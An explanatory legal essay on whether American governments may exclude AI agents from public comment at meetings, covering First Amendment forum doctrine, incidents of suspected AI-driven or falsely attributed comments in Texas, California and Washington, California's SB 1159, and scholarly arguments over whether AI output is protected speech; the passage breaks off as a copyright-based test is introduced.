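# Whether Governments Can Lawfully Exclude or Restrict AI Agents Speaking in Public Forums

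## The question and the First Amendment rules it turns on

Whether American governments may refuse to hear AI agents is a question under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. City councils, school boards and regulatory agencies routinely invite the public to speak to them. AI software can now phone in to a meeting, file a comment on a proposed regulation or write to an official, and can do so thousands of times. Some governments have begun to exclude it.

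Suppose a city council adopts the rule "only natural persons may address the council." "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as distinct from a corporation. An AI agent signs up to speak, and the clerk strikes it from the list. Whether the city has violated anyone's First Amendment rights depends partly on who, if anyone, was going to speak. It also depends on what kind of place or proceeding this is and what kind of rule the government has adopted, which courts consider in nearly every dispute over speech on government property.

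### Agents, operators and three cases

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, with little or no human review. The California Legislature's committee analysis of *SB 1159* describes agents that use tools and internet access to browse websites, fill out forms, write and submit text, and deal with other agents and people, without pausing for a person to check. An agent told to oppose a rezoning might find the hearing date, write the comment and book a speaking slot. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work. To speak at a meeting, the agent uses a synthetic voice, which is speech produced by a machine, whether a person or an AI model wrote the words.

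How much a person has to do with the comment can vary a great deal, and the law may well vary with it.

- Case A: A property owners' association instructs an agent to oppose every agenda item that would allow more apartments. The agent finds such an item, writes a three-minute comment and delivers it by phone. Nobody at the association, or anywhere else, has read the comment.
- Case B: A resident who works nights wants to comment on a bus route. The resident approves a text, which an AI model may have helped to draft, and sends an agent to deliver it.
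- Case C: A resident who cannot speak writes a comment and comes to the meeting, where a device delivers the resident's own words in a synthetic voice.

The council's rule clearly covers the agent in case A. In case C, the resident seems to be addressing the council, with the machine supplying only the sound. Case B is harder to classify because the words are a resident's but the caller is software. California addressed the question in SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" under the state's open-meeting laws, but people may use AI for their own participation at an ordinary human volume.

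### What the First Amendment restrains, and what counts as speech

The First Amendment provides that "Congress shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech, and courts have long applied it to states and cities too. Wilson (2026), in *Reference Guide for Local Government Public Comment Periods*, a bulletin for North Carolina officials, stresses that these words limit government but do not give the public an unrestricted right to speak.

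The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so a video-conferencing service can bar AI callers under its own terms of use without violating it. A clerk who removes an AI caller from a council meeting, however, acts for the city. It can be harder to tell whether the First Amendment applies when an official acts partly as a private citizen. Hodgdon (2025), in *The Evolving Scope of the First Amendment in Municipal Law*, describes *Lindke v. Freed*, in which a Michigan city manager deleted critical comments from his Facebook page and blocked their author. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the Constitution restricts such conduct only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and purported to use that authority in the post concerned.

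The First Amendment does not generally entitle the public to a hearing from bodies that make policy, as the Supreme Court said in 1984, according to the University of North Carolina's *Reference Guide for Local Government Public Comment Periods* (Coates' Canons, 2026). The opportunity to speak usually comes from a statute. California's Ralph M. Brown Act requires local bodies to let "members of the public" address them at regular meetings, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1159* (2026). The Illinois statute at issue in the Illinois Attorney General's *Public Access Opinion 26-001* (2026) gives that opportunity to "any person". Once a council allows public comment, whether under a statute or by choice, the First Amendment governs how it may limit that speech.

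Speech under the First Amendment includes written comments, signs, costumes and other silent expression. Wilson describes a 2025 case in which a man stood silently at the back of a North Carolina board meeting and unfurled a lewd banner. A jury convicted him of disrupting an official meeting, but the state's court of appeals threw out the conviction, in part because it violated his First Amendment rights. The amendment protects private speakers from the government but leaves the government free to choose its own messages, such as the permanent monuments a city displays in its park. The line between private and government speech can blur when a government invites private people to take part. For years, Boston let private groups raise flags of their choosing outside city hall without shaping the messages. The Supreme Court held that the flags were the groups' speech, so the city could not turn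 one away for its religious viewpoint.

In each of these disputes, a person had written or read the words, and a human speaker was responsible for the banner or the flag. Cases B and C also have a human speaker.

### The four kinds of forum

Forum doctrine is the body of rules by which US courts decide how far government may limit speech on property or in proceedings that it controls. The idea behind it is that a government may keep its property for the use it intended, and that a speaker's claim to use the property for something else is stronger in some places than in others. Judge Britt Grant, writing for the full court in the Eleventh Circuit's *McDonough v. Garcia* (2024), a dispute over a Florida city's ban on a regular speaker, found four kinds of forum in the Supreme Court's decisions. (The Eleventh Circuit is the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia.)

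A traditional public forum is a place long open to speech, such as a street or park, and limits on speech are hardest to justify there. A rule based on the content of speech must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few rules pass, and Hodgdon, who advises New York towns, tells them to avoid content-based rules unless they have such an interest and fit the rule closely to it.

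A rule that ignores content and governs only when, where or how people speak faces intermediate scrutiny. It must be narrowly tailored to a significant interest and leave speakers ample other ways to reach their audience. Strict scrutiny also requires narrow tailoring, but the phrase means something looser under intermediate scrutiny. Grant noted that the government need not pick the least restrictive means. It is enough that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule, provided the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A permit requirement for amplified sound on a sidewalk can pass this test. The government must still show that its rule serves its aim. Hodgdon cites a decision against a town that had stopped someone from livestreaming a traffic stop, where the town invoked officer safety but did not show how the ban made officers safer.

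A designated public forum is a place or proceeding that the government has chosen to open to speech generally, such as a municipal theatre. The government may close it again at will. While it stays open, the same two tests apply as in a park.

A limited public forum is a place or proceeding that government opens only for certain speakers or subjects. Limits on speech there must be viewpoint-neutral, favouring no side of an argument, and reasonable in light of the forum's purpose. This standard is far easier to meet. According to Coates' Canons, a local government does not have to choose the best rule, but it must be able to show that its rule supports a legitimate objective, and it should apply the rule consistently, using workable standards. The Supreme Court has called the reasonableness test forgiving, though Grant added that it is not meaningless.

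A nonpublic forum is government property that the government has not opened to public speech, such as a military base, a jail or a school's internal mail system. Limits on speech there must be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral. This is also the test for a limited public forum, so some Supreme Court opinions use the two names interchangeably.

### Four kinds of restriction

The type of forum determines how strictly a court reviews a rule, but the court must also decide what kind of rule it is.

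- A content-based restriction applies to speech because of its subject or message: speakers may address only matters "pertinent to the City".
- Viewpoint discrimination disfavours one side's opinion: speakers may praise village staff but not criticise them.
- A speaker-based restriction turns on who is speaking and not on what that speaker says: only residents and local taxpayers may take the microphone.
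- A manner restriction governs how, when or where people speak, whatever their message: each speaker gets three minutes.

Limits on speaking time are the most familiar manner restriction at public meetings, and Georgetown Law's *Guidance on Public Meetings* (2024) cites federal appeals decisions on limits of three and five minutes. The same guidance covers sign-up rules, which matter for an AI agent trying to book a slot. A public body may require speakers to register beforehand, but it may not give officials "unbridled discretion" to refuse them.

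A single rule can contain more than one kind of restriction, and a restriction that satisfies the forum test may still be too broad or too vague. In *Merriott v. City of Bossier City* (2026), a Louisiana city barred anyone who made "personal, impertinent or slanderous remarks" or became "boisterous" while addressing its council. An online journalist sued after council members repeatedly interrupted his criticism. The Fifth Circuit held that he had a plausible claim that the ban on personal, impertinent and slanderous remarks discriminated by viewpoint, because it depended on whether a council member took offence. The court found the ban on boisterousness neutral as to viewpoint and content, but the city still could not rely on it at this stage of the case. The court found the word "boisterous" overbroad, because it could cover clapping or a change of tone, and so vague that speakers could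 not tell what it prohibited.

Labels on the face of a rule do not bind a court either. The Illinois Attorney General quotes a 1994 Supreme Court opinion for the point that a rule with neutral wording may count as content-based if its manifest purpose is to regulate speech because of the message. Subject to that caution, the tests line up like this:

| Kind of restriction | Traditional or designated public forum | Limited public forum or nonpublic forum |
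|---|---|---|
| Content-based | Strict scrutiny | Reasonable and viewpoint-neutral |
| Viewpoint discrimination | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Speaker-based | In a designated forum, strict scrutiny if the rule shuts out someone from the class for whom the forum is generally open | Reasonable and viewpoint-neutral |
| Manner | Intermediate scrutiny | Reasonable and viewpoint-neutral |

The council's rule about natural persons is speaker-based on its face. A rule against synthetic voices would look more like a manner restriction, and it would apply to the resident in case C as well as the agent in case A.

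### Is a public comment session a designated or a limited public forum?

A public comment session is the part of a government meeting when members of the public may speak. Courts and officials disagree about which of the forum categories in the table it belongs to.

Most recent appeals decisions treat public comment periods at local government meetings as limited public forums. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2024 that the council meetings of Homestead, Florida, are limited public forums, and the Sixth Circuit applied the same label to an Ohio school board's comment period in *Brian Oswald v. Lakota Loc. Sch. Bd* (2025). In *Potanovic v. Town of Stony Point*, the Second Circuit found that a New York town's meetings are not a public forum of any kind while board members hear witnesses, deliberate and vote, but that the public input part is "clearly" a limited public forum. The Fifth Circuit also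 treated Bossier City's meetings as limited public forums, though its decision carries less weight on this point because both sides had agreed to the label.

The Illinois Attorney General takes the other view, writing in January 2026 that an open meeting "typically constitutes a designated public forum", based on a 2009 federal trial court decision. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, considered a case in 2011 about a mayor who would not let a protester speak during a city council's "audience time". Courthouse News reported that the protester won, but that the mayor had conceded that audience time was a designated public forum, so that point was not in dispute.

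Part of the disagreement comes from a change in the Supreme Court's vocabulary. In 1983 the Court gave school board meetings as an example of a designated public forum and described limited-purpose forums as a subset of that category. In 1995, without announcing a change, it began applying the easier reasonableness test to limited forums. Lower courts did not all follow at once. Before 2024 the Eleventh Circuit had three inconsistent lines of precedent. One called a city commission meeting a designated forum and applied heightened scrutiny. Another called council meetings limited forums but still applied heightened scrutiny. A third, from a university case, called the forum limited and applied reasonableness review. Advice to officials still mixes the two tests. Hodgdon gives reasonableness as the test for limited public forums and places public meetings in that category, but says manner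 rules at those meetings must be narrowly tailored to a significant interest. One of the decisions she cites for this is a Florida case whose test the Eleventh Circuit had discarded the year before.

How a court classifies a forum can decide a case. If a city opens a designated forum to the general public, excluding a member of that public must pass strict scrutiny, and a rule on the manner of delivery must pass intermediate scrutiny. In a limited forum, either restriction need only be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral. Viewpoint discrimination is unlawful in both kinds of forum. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* of *Boddy v. Grech*, a June 2026 Sixth Circuit ruling, a school board president unlawfully curtailed a woman's comments on critical race theory because of the view she expressed, even though the court applied the rules for a limited forum.

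Governments have a large say in how courts classify their forums. Homestead let anyone speak at its meetings, resident or not, and the meetings were limited forums only because the city confined comments to city matters. Restricting either subjects or speakers is enough to make a forum limited, which led one Eleventh Circuit judge to ask at argument whether a limited forum is just a designated forum with a content restriction. Judge Nancy Abudu agreed with the result in the Homestead case but objected that this lets the city largely choose how closely courts will examine its own rules. But Coates' Canons warns that a board that allows a very broad range of speech, by policy or by habit, may turn its comment session into a designated public forum.

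## The incidents and the rules they prompted

A handful of incidents between 2023 and 2026 persuaded American officials that AI was being used in public comment, but the evidence varies widely. In some cases AI does seem to have produced the words or the voice. In others, a real person's name appeared on a comment that person never made or approved. Such false attribution doesn't require AI, but officials and reporters have tended to treat evidence of one as evidence of the other. The difference matters in court because a government that limits speech must connect the limit to a problem it actually has. That connection can be looser in a limited public forum than in a designated one.

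### Abusive callers at council meetings

The earliest reports come from the Pacific Northwest and involve only suspected AI speakers. On 24 October 2023 the council of College Place, a city near Walla Walla in Washington State, held a public hearing on property tax revenue. A remote speaker gave a name and address and then began an antisemitic tirade. After the city removed that speaker, another gave a name and address and kept unmuting to shout sexist and racial slurs. Officials believed the first speaker was an AI-generated bot, according to The Northern Light, a newspaper in Blaine, Washington, which took the story from the Walla Walla Union-Bulletin. The newspaper did not report why they believed this.

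Blaine had a similar disruption the night before. An anonymous Zoom user repeated a racial slur during a hearing, and after staff muted the account, the user came back under another name and continued. Staff never identified the user. The deputy city manager said the incident could be connected to bots at other public meetings in Washington State. The newspaper also reported that officials in Beaverton, Oregon, suspected AI in a disruption of their council's meeting on 3 October. These reports are weak evidence of AI involvement, because a person with a Zoom account could have done everything they describe, and human hecklers on video calls also unmute themselves and rejoin under new names.

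Blaine's mayor stopped remote participation in mid-November. Other cities imposed similar limits without mentioning AI. After several remote speakers used hate speech, the City of Alameda, California, announced in *Changes to Public Comment at Alameda City Council meetings* (2023) that only people in the room could comment on matters outside the agenda. It kept Zoom comment for agenda items. Gig Harbor, Washington, went further, with its council voting 5-1 to take comments only in writing or in person from January 2024, according to Gig Harbor Now's *City Council temporarily halts public comment via Zoom* (2023). The member who proposed the change did so reluctantly after hearing of racist and antisemitic phone calls to nearby councils.

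Rules like these would bar an AI agent that phones in, but only because they bar everyone who phones in, including the resident in case B who works nights. A city defending such a rule would not need to prove that any caller was a machine.

A more likely case of an AI caller comes from Austin, Texas, where the city council took a call with racist content during public comment on 7 November 2024. In Government Technology's *Austin Responds to Inflammatory AI-Generated Public Comment*, Councilmember Zohaib Qadri recalled that the voice announced at the end that AI had generated the comment. The local television station KVUE reported that it was unclear whether the call was AI-generated. According to KVUE, the speaker claimed to be a "Zionist" and said that pro-Israel residents would use AI software to sign people up for future meetings and "take all the spots going forward", in response to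 a year of comments and protests from groups that wanted the council to call for a ceasefire in Gaza. Nobody had identified the caller, so it is uncertain whether the caller held those views or wanted to discredit people who do.

Austin offered ten public comment slots of up to three minutes at each meeting, and anyone could register online. Software that registered ten names as soon as sign-up opened could shut out every other speaker, even if no AI spoke at the meeting.

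Austin Monitor editor Pagano (2024) reprinted Mayor Kirk Watson's message to colleagues about the call. Watson wanted to find out how it had happened and how to prevent another, while "protecting the ability of our public to communicate with us". Only a rule against AI speakers or AI voices as such would have covered this call. A ban on deception would not have applied if Qadri correctly remembers that the caller disclosed the use of AI. The racist content could not have justified exclusion, because viewpoint discrimination is unlawful in every kind of forum. Qadri also noted that human speakers sometimes make hateful comments.

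### Mass emails to California's air districts

The incident that did most to produce legislation involved Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. In June 2025 its board considered fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters, to encourage a move to electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal, though it usually gets fewer than six comments on an agenda item. The board rejected the proposal 7-5. It then voted 7-4 to consider less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

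The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology republished the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it.

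That headline goes further than its story, which says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing individual letters, so that a campaign need not send thousands of identical ones. Its chief executive described contacting more than half a million people from the company's database. If about 20,000 of them agreed to send a message, a response rate of roughly 4%, the emails could be explained without fabrication. In that case, AI may have polished or varied letters that real people had approved. The district's review of language patterns and metadata found the emails suspect, but Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that it did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them.

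District staff also contacted about 175 of the people named as senders to ask whether they had sent a message or authorised someone else to send it. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the letters.

Those three denials are good evidence that some false attribution occurred, unless all three people had forgotten clicking a button, but they can't be used to estimate how much. Three out of five is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to about 95% even if the five were a random sample of all the senders. But they were the 3% who chose to answer, and someone startled by a letter they never wrote may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending one. Among the 175, the number who had not written could be anywhere from three to 173. The district said it had too few responses to draw a definitive conclusion.

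People who later cited the incident were less careful. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the original bill, a coalition of city and county associations told state legislators that "many" of those contacted had denied signing on to a message. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, described at least 20,000 comments "generated by AI".

It is also unclear whether the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence, while the district's spokeswoman could not say. Board members were under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The US Attorney in Los Angeles had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's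 ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people took part in the meeting, many of them worried about cost. Environmental and health advocates later asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to find out who funded the campaign and whose names it had used, according to CleanTechnica (2026).

A similar dispute followed at the Bay Area Air Quality Management District, where a campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to send letters about the district's rules. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis quotes Cabaldon's summary of a San Francisco Chronicle investigation, which found that residents whose names appeared on comments had never submitted any. "This was forged," said one San Pablo resident. Such denials are direct evidence of false attribution, but they do not show who or what wrote the letters. Planning Magazine treats the use of AI there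 as an allegation.

### The sign-ins against Washington's millionaires' tax

Washington State has the largest numbers but the weakest evidence of AI. Before a hearing on a bill there, anyone can register online as "pro" or "con" without testifying. In February 2026, more than 100,000 names were registered as "con" on Senate Bill 6346, a proposed 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million a year.

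The figure of about 37,000 suspect entries comes from Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigns for the tax. Its *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say "CON" List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* counts 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, 37,824 in total. The group conceded that some might be different people with common names, but said that some names appeared 50 or even 100 times. It also confirmed more than 100 sign-ins that the people named had not made. Those people included a state senator who sponsored the bill, a former member of Congress and several leaders of unions that support the tax. Someone had registered opposition in one union official's name at 4:32 a.m.

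The House's own count was lower. April Berg, who chairs the House Finance Committee, told the hearing on 24 February that a first review had found more than 19,000 duplicate records and more than 200 people whom someone had signed in without their knowledge, according to The Center Square, a news service. In FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*, Berg explained that staff "did a quick control f", meaning a text search for repeated names. Her written statement, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026), refers to potentially tens of thousands of entries with "fraudulent or duplicate data". A duplicate is not necessarily fraudulent, because a repeated name may belong to one person who registered twice or to two people who share it. The reports establish one or two hundred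 cases of false attribution, plus a much larger number of entries that nobody had sorted.

Opponents of the tax answered that more than 100,000 different names remained after the duplicates were removed. That does not settle much either, because a unique name can still be false. The form asked for a name, an address and contact details, but The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) found no apparent check that the information was accurate. The Senate's Republican leader said duplicates at the earlier Senate hearing were relatively few and appeared on both sides.

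None of the local reporting on the campaign identifies an AI system, a vendor or any AI-written text, and a "con" entry needs hardly any text. Reid Wilson's *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Pluribus News, 2026) nevertheless called the campaign apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The sign-in page used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop bots. GeekWire reported that supporters of the tax pointed to entries made within seconds of each other as a possible sign of automated tools, but a short script working through a list of names, or several people typing, could produce that pattern without AI. Bulk submissions under false names also predate generative AI, as the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 docket on net neutrality showed.

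The House clerk opened an investigation and promised to improve the system. Tax supporters argued that the false entries already broke Washington laws on electronic impersonation and on knowingly giving false information to public servants, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026). As the supporters described them, those laws apply whether or not the impersonator used AI. KUOW also noted that sign-ins are a better measure of how well interest groups organise their members than of public opinion.

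### How SB 1159 came about

Cabaldon, a former mayor of West Sacramento, introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its South Coast story. Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public engagement has always taken some effort, which officials read as a sign of how much people care, and that they lose this sign if AI removes the effort. This concern is broader than fraud, because it would apply even if all 20,000 emails were sincere.

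No legislator voted against the bill at any stage. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists votes of 38-0 in the Senate, 74-0 in the Assembly and 37-0 when the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 20 August. Supporters included local governments, the Bay Area air district and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The governor signed the bill on 30 September as Chapter 863 of the Statutes of 2026. It has no urgency clause and specifies no effective date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

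The bill changed a good deal before it became law. The original version excluded AI from the definitions of "person" and similar terms, with no exception for people who use AI to take part. It also covered the Political Reform Act, which the final law does not. The most important changes came from the Assembly privacy committee, which heard the bill on 23 June, and the Assembly adopted them on 25 June. They protected people who use AI for their own participation, added the ban on faking a person's participation, and replaced "artificial intelligence detection tool" with "disclosure verification tool" to match a related bill.

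The committee's staff noted in their analysis that no government agency treated AI as a person, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

### What each clause provides

SB 1159 amends seven laws on public records, meetings, regulations and planning.

| Law | What it gives the public |
|---|---|
| California Public Records Act | Copies of state and local agency records on request |
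| Legislative Open Records Act | Inspection of the Legislature's records |
| Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act | Open meetings of state bodies |
| Ralph M. Brown Act | Open meetings of local bodies, with a chance to address them |
| Administrative Procedure Act | A chance to comment on proposed state regulations, and rules for state agency hearings |
| California Environmental Quality Act | Comment on environmental reviews, which the agency must consider |
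| California Coastal Act | Participation in the preparation of local coastal programmes |

Each law now excludes "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital" from "person" and similar terms for those who may engage with government. Most of the amendments also exclude them from "member of the public", "interested person" or "participant". The definition of AI is broad, covering machine-based systems with some level of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Corporations and associations are still included. The Public Records Act amendment also excludes "other nonhuman entities". This is odd because the definition of "person" just above it includes corporations, but the Legislature said it intended to keep "legally recognized entities" among those who may take part.

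These amendments do not prohibit a natural person from using AI, agents or robots "to facilitate the person's own engagement" with an agency, including through assistive technology. The volume and frequency must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", but the law gives no number. This provision protects the resident in case C, who speaks through a device, and very probably the resident in case B, who sends an agent to deliver a single approved comment. It does not cover the association in case A, which is not a natural person.

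It is unclear how the permission would apply to the South Coast emails. If 20,000 people each approved one message, each took part at an ordinary volume, and only the total was unusual. One could object that the consultant, not the residents, used the AI. Cabaldon cited the emails as a reason for the bill, but its text does not resolve the question.

Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" that meets the standards of California's AI Transparency Act to determine whether AI is present. That act requires the makers of large generative AI systems to offer a free tool that recognises content from their own systems. According to the Assembly analysis, the tool covers images, audio and video. It could help an agency detect a synthetic voice on a phone line, if the agency tried the right company's tool. It would not help with emails or written comments, and the South Coast incident involved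 nothing else. Detecting AI also would not establish that an agency may disregard a comment, since the tool might well flag the voice in case C, which the permission protects.

**The ban on faking a person's participation.** A new section 8319 of the Government Code forbids anyone to "knowingly" use AI to pretend that a human being appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. The section is separate from the seven laws and applies to dealings with government agencies in general. It covers more than false attribution, since it would also apply to an agent posing as a resident who does not exist. But it states no penalty, and it applies only when AI is used, so it would not cover forged sign-ins like Washington's if the forger used an ordinary script. Nor would it cover a caller like Austin's, which admits to being AI.

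California already had a law on bots, but it applies only to deception meant to sell something or to influence a vote in an election. It doesn't cover a forged letter to an air board, so section 8319 fills a gap.

SB 1159 opens with the Legislature's findings. According to one, the seven laws presuppose participants with "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment, and membership in the political community", all of which AI systems lack. This language has no legal force of its own, so clerks will not have to decide whether a caller is conscious. Its reasoning would also exclude corporations, which are not conscious but count as persons under the same laws. In another finding, the Legislature predicts that automated comments would overwhelm agencies and drown out real people, and calls the threat "not theoretical". Its example comes from Britain, where AI platforms that write objections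 to planning applications led experts to warn that such systems will overwhelm public bodies. The findings do not mention South Coast or any other American incident. If a court ever asks what evidence the Legislature had, the committee analyses will be more useful than the statute.

### Does SB 1159 bar AI speech?

The text on GovBuddy prohibits only faking a person's participation. No other clause requires a clerk to hang up on an AI caller or an agency to delete an AI-written comment. The exclusion changes who is entitled to be heard under state law, but a council may still choose to listen to an AI agent.

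Suppose the clerk of a California city strikes the agent in case A from the speakers' list in January 2027. Under the Brown Act the agent is not a "member of the public", so state law gives it no claim to a slot. That claim was already weak before SB 1159, as the Assembly committee's staff suggested. The association that sent the agent can argue instead that the association itself is commenting and the agent is only the tool it chose. The Legislature's findings support this argument, because they endorse the US patent office's view that AI systems are tools to support human activity. SB 1159 does not resolve the question, because it neither permits nor forbids what the association did.

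The First Amendment question also remains, because forum doctrine applies regardless of how state law defines a person. If the association sued, a court would examine the clerk's refusal and any city rule behind it. Anyone who challenged SB 1159 itself would have trouble identifying speech that its definitions forbid. Planning Magazine said the bill would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, which is roughly accurate as long as "AI-generated feedback" doesn't include a resident's own comment written with AI help.

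In practice, the law may lead officials to exclude more than it covers. A clerk who hears a synthetic voice can now cite a statute. The law provides no procedure for deciding that a commenter is an AI and no appeal for a person the agency mistakes for one. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition both raised this gap in opposing the bill.

### Local rules on AI speakers

The rules for speakers at public meetings in Sugar Land, Texas, forbid disruptive conduct, including shouting, repetitive comments, and playing "music, videos, recordings, or AI". Violators may get a verbal warning or be removed from the meeting. Anyone removed cannot attend that body's meetings in person for 60 days, but can watch online and has five business days to appeal to the city manager.

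The rule appears to be aimed at a person at the microphone who holds up a phone or a loudspeaker. It would not reach a resident who reads out a speech that AI wrote. On its face it would reach the resident in case C, who can speak only through a machine, since the rules sheet makes no exception for assistive devices. Sugar Land prohibits synthetic sound whoever wrote the words, which is nearly the opposite of California's rule protecting synthetic sound if a person is taking part through it.

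Austin has not announced such a ban. After the 2024 call, a spokesperson told Government Technology that the city was looking for ways to protect speaker registration without reducing access. The spokesperson said the city would not edit or pre-screen comments and does not publish its technology security measures. In July 2025 the council voted 11-0 to replace its meeting rules. The official summary, reproduced in Y'ALL, City Hall's *Item 105* (2025), lists procedures for speaker registration and does not mention AI or the call. The city was still taking testimony by telephone in August 2026, with advance registration, according to the City of Austin's *Budget Meeting Public Comment* (2026).

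Keeping security measures private makes sense if they are the usual tests to stop bots from filling in a form. Secrecy would be harder to defend if staff were judging which callers sound artificial, because a public body may not give officials unlimited discretion over who gets to sign up, and nobody could check how they were using that discretion.

The South Coast district is considering a third approach, requiring human verification for every electronic comment. That would address forged names more directly than a rule about AI, but it would burden everyone who comments. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to hybrid public comment, told Planning Magazine that people may stay away if they fear a leak of their data, and suggested asking for something small, such as a ZIP code. Asking for a ZIP code would be easier on commenters, but it would not have stopped anyone who already had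 a list of residents' names and addresses.

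## The case that AI agents can be excluded because no person is speaking

The simplest defence of a rule against AI agents is that no person is speaking. If so, a council that hangs up on an agent has not abridged anyone's freedom of speech, and a court need not ask what kind of forum the meeting was. The defence depends on two claims. The first, which few lawyers dispute, is that a machine has no First Amendment rights of its own. The second is that when an agent composes a comment that no person has written, read or approved, as in case A, the comment isn't any person's speech either. Lawyers argue mostly about the second claim, because a person always set the agent to work.

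A city hardly needs to argue that no person is speaking if its public comment session is a limited public forum. If a court instead treats the session as a designated forum and applies strict scrutiny, that argument may be the city's best defence.

### Salib's argument from the missing speaker

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers each possible speaker behind a model's output and argues that none of them is speaking. He was writing about safety laws, such as a rule against releasing a model that gives out the formula for a new chemical weapon. He feared that courts would strike down such laws if they treated everything a model produces as protected speech.

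Salib first argues that a model's output is not the speech of the company that made it. He accepts the Supreme Court's 2011 holding that video games are speech because their designers use them to communicate ideas. He also thinks that the owner of a simple bot that reposts praise of Donald Trump on Twitter speaks through it, even without choosing the wording of every post. But the makers of a large language model have no such message, because they want a system that can produce text on nearly any subject, and most of its output concerns things they have never thought about. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say. Developers do train models to have certain values, but Salib compares this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the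 mother has not said that she loves Aunt Jennifer.

Salib then considers whether a model's output is the user's speech. He imagines that Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain, and the mistake is Betty's. Salib actually got the poem from GPT-4, and he thinks a model's user is a listener, as Amber is. He allows two exceptions. If Amber likes the poem and chants it in the street, she adopts it as her own speech. If a model repeats a user's words verbatim, it is acting as a scribe, and the words are the user's. The adoption exception covers the resident in case B, and the resident in case C wrote every word, so Salib's argument gives a city no reason to exclude either of them.

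The remaining question is whether the AI itself has free speech rights. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that little in existing law rules out such rights for a sufficiently advanced AI, since its output could inform public debate and help people find the truth. Salib replies that Belgians' speech can do the same, yet Belgians in Belgium have no rights under the US Constitution. He also asks whether an AI that could take part in self-government would get one vote or one for each copy. Courts do not let the government restrict some speakers to equalize the amount of speech, and Salib questions whether that principle could survive speakers that copy themselves at almost no cost. The same concern applies on a smaller scale to a council meeting with ten speaking slots.

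Salib's account fits a person chatting with a model better than it fits case A. His user wants something new from the model. The property owners' association had already decided to tell the council that it opposes more apartments before the agent wrote anything, much as the owner of the Trump bot had settled on his message. Unlike the Trump bot, though, the association's agent makes up the reasons. Suppose the association cares about parking and the agent tells the council that the apartments would overcrowd the schools. Salib could fairly answer that the association has said nothing about schools, but it is much harder to argue that the association has not expressed opposition to the apartments.

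He also argued that a user who did want to speak through a model would struggle, because even very careful prompting could not confine its output to the user's own thoughts. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but current models follow instructions much more closely, and an agent given a position and a list of arguments will usually stick to them. The argument now depends mostly on what the user is trying to do.

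Others reach Salib's conclusion by different routes. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a requirement of "speech certainty", which Columbia Journalism Review explains as the idea that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. The association in case A would fail, since it has no idea what its agent told the council. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models have no intent to communicate and so produce no speech at all, according to Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*

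Other writers find a human speaker behind most AI text. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects what people create with a model, because the model is their tool, though the model has no rights of its own. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have courts look for a "human link" by asking how much of the training data people wrote and how far prompts shape the result, and finds that link unbroken for current chatbots. But knowing that a model learned from human writing doesn't identify anyone the council silenced, so only the question about prompts helps much with public comment.

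### A test borrowed from copyright

If only some AI text is a person's speech, courts need a way to identify it. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, proposed one in a 2026 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University. She took it from copyright law, where judges and officials have long had to decide who authored something a machine made.

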